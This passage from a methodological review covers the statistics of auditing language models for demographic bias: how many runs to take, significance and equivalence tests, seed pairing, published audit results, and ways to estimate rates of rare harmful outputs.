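In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) set out to standardize the number of repeats for audits of which brands a chatbot recommends. The first version of the paper recommended 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmatory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The second version withdrew these recommendations because the variance figures they were based on turned out to come from synthetic data in the analysis code.

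An auditor can instead run a pilot of about ten runs per prompt, then calculate the number of runs needed as 4 × (variance between runs of one prompt) / (variance between prompts). With that many runs, 80% of the variance in the prompts' average scores reflects real differences between the prompts. For 250 different questions put to three models, one run was enough. For five versions of one Valentine's gift question, which named different recipients such as a husband or a girlfriend, the formula gave 56 runs, with an uncertainty range that started at 19 and had no finite upper limit. A counterfactual audit is much more like the gift question because its versions are nearly the same, so a number of runs that easily tells different questions apart may be too few to tell two names apart.

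Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the protocol, and all the original data came from the same research group. However, the rule held up in a pre-registered test on three outside datasets. Variance estimates from ten runs predicted the measured reliability of the averages to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 comparisons. Only one of the datasets had more than ten runs per prompt, and in that dataset the estimates from the first ten runs were also accurate for averages of 20 and 50 runs.

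Reliability is also easier to reach than power. In Żatuchin's simulations of one model and one prompt under two conditions, five runs per condition detected a "large" effect only 15% to 19% of the time with the main test, and 80% power took 15 to 25 runs. The simulations measured effect size with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random answer from one condition scores higher than one from the other, minus the reverse probability. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the gap in approval probability. A "large" effect is therefore a gap of 47 points, and the usual labels would call the 8-point loan gap negligible, so these run counts would badly mislead a loan auditor.

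Older studies often chose the number of draws by checking when a score settled. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues plotted *FairPair*'s bias measure against the number of samples, up to 500. According to the text, the measure starts to settle at about 100 samples, which is the number they used, but according to the plot's caption, it starts to settle at about 300 for most models. A curve that looks flat can still be too noisy to answer the auditor's question. With 100 draws per version, for example, the estimate of the loan gap has a standard error of 7 points, nearly as large as the gap.

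*CEB* (2024), a benchmark for stereotypes and toxicity, ran its text-writing tests five times at temperature 0.8. The average stereotype score, on a scale of about 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.1 points between runs, and the paper describes the variance as generally small. But each score is an average over 100 prompts, which divides the random variation by ten, so individual answers to the same prompt must typically have varied by about 1 to 11 points. All five runs used the same prompts, so they measure only the second term of the variance formula. A different set of 100 prompts might have changed the scores much more.

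### Error bars with few cases

Most published error bars are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It fails worst when every draw gives the same result. If a system approves an application in ten out of ten draws, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

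Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. With *s* approvals in *N* draws and no prior preference for any approval probability, the Bayesian interval comes from a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *N* − *s*) distribution. For ten approvals in ten draws, both methods give a lower limit of about 72%. In simulations with 100 items, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items.

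Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the ordinary method is good enough when its assumptions hold, though they decline to name a number of items at which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large samples. That seems right, but the problem at 100 items is modest, and their simulations include many systems with success rates near 0 or 100%, where the ordinary method is weakest. For a loan system that approves about half the time, the ordinary method works fairly well with 100 independent draws.

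Dependence between cases is the larger danger, as Qiu's 51% coverage shows, and the two papers suggest different remedies for it. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that ordinary intervals were unreliable on small samples, as were clustered standard errors, the usual correction. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable, but they had generated the data from that same model, which favors it.

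Qiu instead estimates ρ from a pilot or earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the mathematics problems, this restored coverage for average accuracy to between 93% and 98% when each template had several variants. But coverage was as low as 76% when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which matters for audits that check whether a biased answer *ever* appears. When nearly all the cases come from two or three templates, the audit's own data reveal little about how much templates differ, so auditors probably have to rely on a pilot or earlier results.

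Qiu also found that predictions were off by 13% to 35% when they ignored what fraction of the available pool the test used. If a lender has 500 files and the auditor tests 400 chosen at random, the first term of the variance formula shrinks to a fifth of its size, but only for conclusions about those 500 files, not for conclusions about next year's applicants.

### Choosing the most informative queries

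Random sampling uses many queries on cases that hardly change the estimate. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents Bounded Active Fairness Auditing, a method that chooses its queries as it goes. The method applies to systems that score texts and requires a large pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are known. It estimates the difference between two groups in AUC, the probability that the system scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

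1. The auditor queries the system on a small starting set.
2. The method trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, within a tolerance. One makes the gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can. The true gap should lie between them.
3. The auditor queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, and the method retrains them.
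4. The audit stops when half the distance between the two gaps falls below the chosen error.

The researchers tested the method on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately made unfair, using comments from news sites. The method needed 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's professions from their biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05 on the biographies, the difference was small, at 148 queries against 212, and a simpler variant needed only 100.

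These counts come from comparing the estimates with a known answer, which a real auditor doesn't have. The auditor has to rely on the upper and lower bounds, whose quality depends on how well the small models imitate the audited system. The method also assumes each text has one fixed score, so although it could help choose which of 50,000 loan files to test, it would not reduce the 600 draws per name needed on a single file.

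Auditors can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that hospitals, employers or civil-society groups each query the same model with their own cases and exchange only summary statistics, which keeps sensitive files private. Each organization's cases reflect the people it deals with, so the combined set is broader than any single organization's, and the auditors should treat each organization's cases as a cluster.

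### Stopping early without raising the false-alarm rate

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they become significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. An auditor who does this with an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points will wrongly find bias in a fair system about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow continuous checking. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is unfair. A simple version for the loan audit works like this:

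1. The gambler starts with two accounts of 50 cents. One bets that the system favors A, and the other that it favors B.
2. The auditor draws one decision under each name. If the decisions agree, no money changes hands.
3. If they differ, the account that bet on the approved name gains a fixed share of its balance, say 16%, and the other account loses 16%.
4. The auditor reports a gap as soon as the accounts together hold $20.

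If the system is fair, either name is equally likely to win a differing pair, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. A theorem from probability theory then limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 1 in 20, which gives the 5% false-alarm rate however often the auditor checks the results.

The number of pairs saved depends on the size of the gap. If the system approved A 97% of the time and B 4% of the time, the auditor could stop after about 27 pairs, or sooner with larger stakes. For the 8-point loan gap, the test would take about 580 pairs on average, barely fewer than the fixed plan's 600, and some audits would run far longer. A stake of 16% is close to ideal for that gap, but an auditor wouldn't know the gap in advance, so the published method adjusts the stake as results come in. The auditor can't predict how long the test will run, but it will almost certainly detect a real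 gap eventually, while the fixed plan misses it one time in five.

Sequential tests suit a regulator or lender that monitors a system in use, where new decisions keep arriving and nobody can set a final sample size. Each new pair can come from a different application. An auditor whose budget runs out before the gambler reaches $20 has not shown that the system is fair, since a small gap may take more draws to detect.

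## Testing whether a group difference is more than chance

After collecting the draws, the auditor has to determine whether the system favors one name or its outputs just vary at random. Random variation is as likely to favor A as B, while bias favors one of them, so the auditor has to keep track of which name each difference favors. The auditor also has to treat each application as one observation, no matter how many draws were taken.

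### One signed difference per case

The auditor first averages the draws. If the system approves an application in 6 of 10 draws under name A and 5 of 10 under name B, that application contributes a single number, +10 percentage points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues instead plan to take a majority vote over five draws of each version, and they warn that voting changes the size of a gap. In the loan example, a five-draw vote would turn the 8-point gap into 14.5 points. If the approval rates were 10% and 2%, the same 8-point gap would shrink to less than 1 point. An auditor should therefore use majority voting only if the lender's system uses it.

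### McNemar's test for one draw per version

Suppose an auditor submits 30 applications once under each name and gets these results.

| | System approves B | System refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| System approves A | 11 | 10 |
| System refuses A | 2 | 7 |

The 18 applications with matching decisions don't favor either name, so the exact McNemar test uses only the other 12. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses can come out in 4,096 ways, and 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 of those have at least ten heads. That is 1.9%, or 3.9% after adding the equally lopsided results in B's favor. The 3.9% is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this uneven if the name has no effect, and it is just below the usual threshold of 5%. If the split had been 9 to 3, the p-value would have been 14.6%.

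The comparison with coin tosses holds no matter how much the system's outputs vary from run to run. If the system approves an application with probability *p* under either name, the chance that it approves only A is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that it approves only B is the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the test is therefore valid with one draw per version, as long as the cases are independent. The auditor doesn't need a self-disagreement baseline for this test.

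### A permutation test for averaged draws

When the auditor has averaged several draws, the gaps differ in size as well as direction, and a sign-flip permutation test uses both. If the name has no effect, the labels "A" and "B" are interchangeable within each application, so a gap of +20 points could as easily have been −20. The auditor tries every combination of signs, averages the gaps each time, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

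Suppose six applications have gaps of +30, +20, +20, +10, +10 and −10 points, an average of 13.3. There are 64 ways to assign signs to these gaps, and 8 of them give an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 8/64, or 12.5%. If all six gaps had been positive, the p-value would have been 2/64, or 3.1%, the lowest possible with six applications, no matter how many extra draws are taken from them. With one draw per version, the sign-flip test gives the same answer as McNemar's test.

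In the first study of Young and Matthews's audit of pain management, Gemma 3 12B rated pain 0.117 points higher for patients with Hispanic women's names than for patients with White men's names. A test that treated the 60 pairs of responses as independent gave a p-value of 1.5%. But those pairs came from six cases, so a test that treated each case as one unit could not have given a p-value below 3.1%.

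With 50 cases there are about 10¹⵵ combinations of signs, so software tries a random selection. Young and Matthews first used 10,000 combinations and the same stream of random numbers for all their comparisons. Between two interim runs, one corrected p-value fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, crossing the usual 5% threshold, although the data for that comparison had not changed. They then switched to 200,000 combinations and gave each comparison its own stream.

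### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who compares seven groups with a reference group, using a 5% threshold each time, has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. There are two common corrections:

- *Holm* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%.
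- *Benjamini-Hochberg* ranks all *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank *k*, that is no more than 5% × *k*/*m*. Everything up to that rank counts as a finding. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings are then false.

The Holm correction suits a verdict on one system with a few comparisons, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search. With either method, the auditor should list the comparisons before seeing the data. Otherwise they could make a chance result look real by leaving out comparisons that showed no significant difference, or hide a real gap by adding pointless ones.

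### Showing that a gap is small

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the audit was too small. Suppose an audit of 600 applications, with one draw per name, finds a gap of 1 point with a standard error of 2.9. The result is far from significant, but the 90% interval runs from −3.7 to +5.7 points, so the data are compatible with a 5-point gap. If 2,400 applications gave the same estimate, the interval would run from −1.4 to +3.4, which excludes a 5-point gap.

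An equivalence test needs a margin, here 5 points, which the auditor states in advance. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to show that the gap is below +5 points and the other to show that it is above −5. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. The larger audit passes and the smaller one doesn't, so the auditor has to report the smaller one as inconclusive, not as "no bias".

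A gap can also be significant and still lie inside the margin, meaning it is real but smaller than the size the auditor decided matters. A lender that chose a margin of 10 points could pass with an 8-point gap, given enough data. The right margin can't be determined statistically, so the auditor has to justify the choice in the report.

### Gaps that cancel between cases

All of these tests concern the average gap. With enough files, the earlier system that favored A on half of them and B on the other half would pass an equivalence test. The estimate of δ² described earlier would reveal the problem, and an auditor with repeated draws can also test for it directly:

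1. For each application, square the gap between the two names, then add up the squares.
2. Within each application, shuffle the decisions between the two names at random and calculate the total again.
3. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The share of shuffles with a total at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

A small p-value shows that the name matters on some applications, whether it favors A or B. To find which ones, the auditor can use half of the draws to sort the applications into those that seem to favor A and those that seem to favor B, then check whether the pattern holds in the other half, since differences due to chance won't persist. With only one draw per version, the auditor can still compare types of application chosen in advance, such as files with and without a missed payment.

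When prompts to Gemma 3 stated race and sex, changing the identity changed the pain rating in 8.3% of pairs, the same rate as repeating the identical prompt. Both rates come from pairs whose two prompts used different random seeds. Young and Matthews instead compared the 8.3% for repeated prompts with 10.5% for identity pairs that shared a seed. They took the higher rate, with changes in both directions, as a sign of cancelling effects, meaning that the model reacts to identity without consistently favoring anyone. The evidence for this is weak because the two rates they compared came from different seed setups.

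### Pairing on the random seed

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. If the loan system's decision is a single word, the software in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves the application when the number is below the approval probability. With the same seed, both versions get the same number. The system approves both if that number is below 0.52, approves only A if it is between 0.52 and 0.60, and refuses both if it is above 0.60. The decisions now differ in 8% of pairs instead of 49.6%, and B is always the one refused. A test would need about 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 600 without a shared seed.

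Real systems rarely come close to this, especially in long answers. Once the two texts differ by a single token, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Young and Matthews divided the flip rate on shared seeds by the flip rate on different seeds, so a ratio of 1 means sharing the seed made no difference.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.95 |
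| Qwen3 14B | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Of the 22 configurations that ran with a seed, 11 showed no benefit. One was GPT-4.1 mini, with a ratio of 1.03, although Young and Matthews had required the provider to honor every setting. Two other models ran without a working seed because the provider of Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't accept one and the service running Beam, an open-weight model, ignored it. Their ratios were 0.93 and 0.94, so a ratio slightly below 1 doesn't show that a seed works. A more direct check, which the study didn't make, is to send one prompt several times with the same seed and see whether the answers match.

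If the provider ignores the seed, the two draws are independent. The signed tests remain valid, but an auditor who planned for 100 pairs will probably miss the gap.

Shared seeds cause a worse problem when the auditor compares flip rates, because the baseline for self-disagreement has to use different seeds. In the loan example, the auditor would compare a flip rate of 8% with a baseline of 49% and see nothing wrong, even though every flip goes against B. In the pain audit, Gemma 3's decision on strong opioids differed between the patient's two stated identities in 5.7% of pairs with a shared seed and 19.3% of pairs with different seeds, against a baseline of 17.9%.

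### The pain audit's results

Young and Matthews compared eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes, with a White man as the reference. After a first study of four small models on six cases, they tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All 24 configurations answered the six original cases, and 17 of those configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. In total, they analyzed 58,080 responses.

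Before correction, 25 of the 1,386 comparisons had a p-value below 5%. None survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study. The correction was stricter than necessary because it included 672 comparisons that used only the six original cases and could never have survived it. But the reported p-values imply that nothing would have survived even if those comparisons had been left out.

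Six differences remained significant after the Holm correction within a configuration, and all six favored Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than White men's, whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning on, it also offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often. All six differences appeared only when the prompt stated race instead of implying it through a name. Young and Matthews suggest that models may have learned to respond carefully to an explicit label, but did not test this.

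The equivalence tests gave much tighter bounds on pain ratings than on opioid decisions. The table covers the Q-Pain cases, with 238 comparisons for each outcome.

| Outcome | Equivalent within the wider margin | Equivalent within the narrower margin | Margin needed to include every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 238 within 0.5 | 237 within 0.25 | 0.253 |
| Opioid offered | 229 within 10 points | 170 within 5 points | 16.3 points |
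| High dose recommended | 222 within 10 points | 118 within 5 points | 15.7 points |

For patients with chronic pain, a change typically has to be about two points to matter to them, so the pain ratings are strong evidence against a meaningful average gap on these cases. The opioid results are weaker evidence because, for some models and identities, the data can't exclude a gap larger than the 8 points in the loan example. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered the reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so bias had little chance to appear in them.

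The baselines don't rule out effects that cancel out across cases. Repeating an identical prompt changed the high-dose decision in 0.2% to 24% of pairs, depending on the configuration. Across all outcomes, changing the identity raised the rate of differing answers by a median of half a percentage point and at most 4.2 points. For a yes-or-no decision, changing the identity would produce a half-point increase if it shifted the probability of a yes by about 7 percentage points in each case, whether up or down.

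Differences between configurations were much larger than differences between identities. For the same White male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The largest gap between identities on this outcome was under 10 percentage points. The same Gemma model recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often at 16-bit precision on a hosted service than at 4-bit precision on the researchers' own machines. The software and prompt format also differed between those two setups. A hospital that switches between configurations like these could change its patients' doses without changing the model.

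An audit can easily find no bias if the models can copy their answers from the prompt. In an early pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a copied number can't reveal bias in assessment. They did not register their hypotheses in advance and finalized them after seeing the first study's results, so the whole audit is exploratory.

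### FairFund-Bench and the attempt to extend it

The question format can also affect the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White claimants, with no clear difference between Black and White claimants. An auditor could therefore have reported a bias for or against Asian claimants, depending on the format.

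Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals differed only in the name, most models split the money equally almost every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When each name came with a different story, the gap was $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. That may be right, but both figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation always increases them. Models that split the money equally have no such variation. An auditor would need a placebo comparison between arbitrary groups to show how much of the $121 is due to chance.

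Vohra and Ravikiran included such a placebo when they tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 12 profiles from each field under 40 names and asked five models for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. This gave 36 planned contrasts across four groups, three fields and three formats. Their main test was whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring changed between ratings and rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that the interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

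None of the 36 contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a small advantage in ratings remains possible. In lending, Black applicants were rated 0.045 points higher than White applicants (interval 0.016 to 0.074), a difference that would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

To check that their method could detect a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals around both of these estimates included zero. The method therefore works for moderate gaps, but the gaps in dispute are smaller.

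The equivalence margins were the effects that Lukk had published. In hiring, the difference in ratings could be bounded at 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. Any ranking penalty could be bounded at 0.052 positions, inside the margin of 0.067, but only after 600 groups of candidates were added once the first results had been seen. The ranking data for lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as the margin. Comparing a gap with margins like these can show whether an earlier finding carries over to a new field, but not whether the gap is small enough to be harmless.

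The models ran at temperature 0, but Vohra and Ravikiran admit that this did not make the answers repeatable. Two of the services added sampling that the researchers couldn't control, and the study's equivalence bounds don't include variation between runs. Independent noise in single answers already widens the intervals, but a single run can't reveal variation that affects all of its answers, such as a change in the provider's hardware. A standard error about 15% larger would have pushed the bound on hiring ratings past the margin.

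The largest effect in the paper came from the order of the candidates. Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. However, the interval for the difference between the two includes zero. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim that the effects are comparable, but not the abstract's claim that verdicts reflect how the audit was built more than demographic bias. An auditor who asks for rankings has to rotate the order so that no group appears first more often than another.

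A statistically significant difference can still come from a flaw in the test's design. In one check, researchers reworded the instructions, and Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower, with an interval far from zero. This happened because the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. On shared applications, the new wording had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations or less.

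### Audits that did find gaps

Whether an audit needs a baseline for how often a model disagrees with itself depends on what the audit measures. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in 801 real applications for teaching jobs. Eight models, all now old, generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and White applicants. The researchers didn't report how often the models disagreed with themselves, and didn't need to, because they compared average ratings in a stated direction and treated each real application as a cluster. Random variation would have widened the confidence intervals without favoring a group.

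Flip rates are much harder to interpret without a baseline. EQUITRIAGE, the earlier emergency-triage audit by Young and Matthews, found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models. Bellibatlu and colleagues list it among the audits with no measured baseline, so the flip rates alone aren't enough to tell how many of those changes the swap caused.

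Audits need repeated trials even when they use good significance tests. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an automated résumé audit that tests each of nine fairness measures for significance and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Its developers still say they need to validate it with repeated trials before anyone relies on the results outside the company, including in legal disputes.

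Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, first measured how often each model disagreed with itself. They ran ten models five times on 352 children's emergency cases, using greedy decoding. Seven models gave identical answers every time. The researchers excluded one model because it gave the same answer in all five runs on only 3.7% of cases. The remaining models varied widely in how they reacted to added details about the patient. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained for triage changed only 5.3% of its answers, but MedGemma-27B-Text-IT kept its original urgency level in only 28% of tests that added the patient's race or language. Random variation can't explain this difference, because both models had given identical answers in all five repeated runs.

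However, Aljohani and colleagues compared each labeled version with an unlabeled one, so these shifts are not gaps between groups. With the original Qwen2.5-7B, adding "White" changed 15.9% of answers and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%. Both labels made answers less urgent slightly more often than more urgent, by 1.7 percentage points for "White" and 2.0 for "Non-Hispanic Black". The model was sensitive to the added label, but it treated the two groups almost equally on average.

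The results for language were different. Adding that the patient spoke English made Qwen2.5-7B's answer less urgent in 14.2% of cases and more urgent in 4.8%. Adding that the patient needed an interpreter made it less urgent in 8.8% and more urgent in 17.1%, despite instructions to ignore language. These figures suggest a real difference in favor of patients who need an interpreter. To confirm it, an auditor could compare the two labeled versions of each case directly and apply McNemar's test to the cases where their urgency levels differ.

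## Looking for rare biased outputs

The tests described so far compare average outcomes, so they can miss bias that appears in one answer in a hundred or a thousand. Suppose a system writes reference letters, and about one letter in a thousand praises a female engineer for her warmth but leaves out her engineering work. The average quality of the letters would barely change, but an engineer described this way might miss out on a job.

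### How many letters an auditor has to read

If the stereotype appears in each letter with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* independent letters contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 299 letters if *p* is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

By the same formula, if *n* letters contain no stereotype, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate *n* letters would all be free of stereotypes only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 letters with no stereotype, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 stereotyped letters in every million.

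Comparing two groups takes more letters. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 letters per group, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

These figures assume that each letter answers a different request. Suppose instead that only one request in a hundred can produce the stereotype, and that it does so 10% of the time, so the overall rate is again 0.1%. An auditor who generates one letter for each of 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of seeing the stereotype. An auditor who generates 300 letters for each of ten requests has less than a 10% chance, because probably none of the ten can produce it.

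### Measures that take the worst of several answers

Some benchmarks report the worst of several answers instead of a rate. In RealToxicityPrompts, published by Samuel Gehman and colleagues in 2020, language models continued each prompt 25 times, and software scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The benchmark also reports the chance that at least one of the 25 scores reaches 0.5.

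Measures like these depend heavily on *k*, the number of answers per prompt. The table shows the chance of at least one stereotype in *k* answers when the rate per answer is 1% for one group and 2% for another.

| Answers per prompt | Group with a 1% rate | Group with a 2% rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 17 points |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 23 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100% | 0.7 points |

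An auditor could report a gap of 23 points or almost no gap for the same system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies the same formula to harmful answers in general. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who tries 32 times has about a 3% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

The number of answers collected can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They took one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1.

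| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With fewer than about 1,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. With more, the order reversed.

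A worst-of-*k* measure suits a user who can keep trying until the system gives a harmful answer. The engineer gets only one letter, so her risk is the proportion of letters that are biased. An auditor who publishes a worst-of-*k* figure should also report that proportion.

### When most flagged answers are harmless

Auditors can't read a million letters themselves, so they usually have another language model grade them. When stereotyped letters are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 0.1% of letters are stereotyped, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 letters, it flags 90 of the 100 stereotyped letters and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged letters, or about 8%, are stereotyped, and the apparent rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

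If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, a simple correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The corrected estimate here is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But the correction is unreliable when the true rate is far below the false-positive rate. If the auditor thought the grader wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless letters instead of 1%, the estimate would double to 0.2%. At 1.1%, it would be negative. Measuring the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 letters that people had already checked.

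Having people read only the 1,089 flagged letters takes much less work. If they confirm that 90 contain stereotypes and the grader's sensitivity is 90%, the estimated total is 100. Estimating the sensitivity is harder, because the ten missed letters are among the almost 99,000 that the grader didn't flag. The auditor can mix in letters known to contain stereotypes and count how many the grader catches, though the stereotypes in the real letters may be subtler.

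Errors that affect both groups equally make a real gap harder to detect, though they don't create a false one. With this grader, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 4,500 letters per group instead of 2,300. A grader that flags harmless letters about women more often than harmless letters about men is worse, because it creates a false gap.

Grader errors matter even more in worst-of-*k* measures. Even if every answer were harmless, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 draws. Olmo-3's figure of 17.9% suggests that the grader Angell and colleagues used made such errors less often, at least on Olmo-3's answers.

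In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) replayed real ChatGPT prompts while changing the user's stored name. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A chatbot that ignored the name and chose at random would sometimes suggest education projects for a woman's name and engineering projects for a man's, but it would do the reverse just as often. To account for both chance and an oversensitive grader, the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones.

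When the researchers told the grader which answer went to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. With the groups hidden from the grader, they measured a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes that averaged a fraction of 1% in each of nine areas of use. The rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

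Stereotyped pairs can be common even when the net rate is low. A net rate of 0.1% could come from 0.1% stereotyped pairs and no reverse ones, or from 5.1% stereotyped pairs and 5.0% reverse ones. The grader was less reliable on race than on gender. On gender, its ratings correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings and agreed with them on the direction of the stereotype 90% of the time. For comparisons between Hispanic and White users, the figures were 0.34 and 42%, so an auditor should not rely on such a grader for those comparisons without human review.

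### Estimating rates too low to sample

If the biased output is a particular word or phrase, the auditor may be able to calculate its probability without sampling, by multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. This takes one run of the model but requires access to the probabilities. It also measures only that wording at that point in the text, and a letter can belittle someone in thousands of other ways.

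*Importance sampling* can handle varied wording. The auditor samples from an altered model that produces the rare output often, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues do it as follows:

1. They collect safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets.
2. They add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common.
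3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose the altered model writes stereotyped letters 20% of the time, and is 200 times as likely as the original to write each of those letters. Each one then counts as 1/200 of a letter, so the estimated rate for the original is 20%/200, or 0.1%. The estimate would be based on about 200 stereotyped letters in a thousand from the altered model, compared with about one in a thousand from the original.

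In tests on harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model has to produce the same kinds of bias as the original. If the original leaves out women's achievements while the altered one mostly writes open insults, the estimate will probably be too low. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for similar ones.

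*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that doesn't require altering the model. It periodically shifts sampling toward partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful, but it needs the model's internal representations to identify them.

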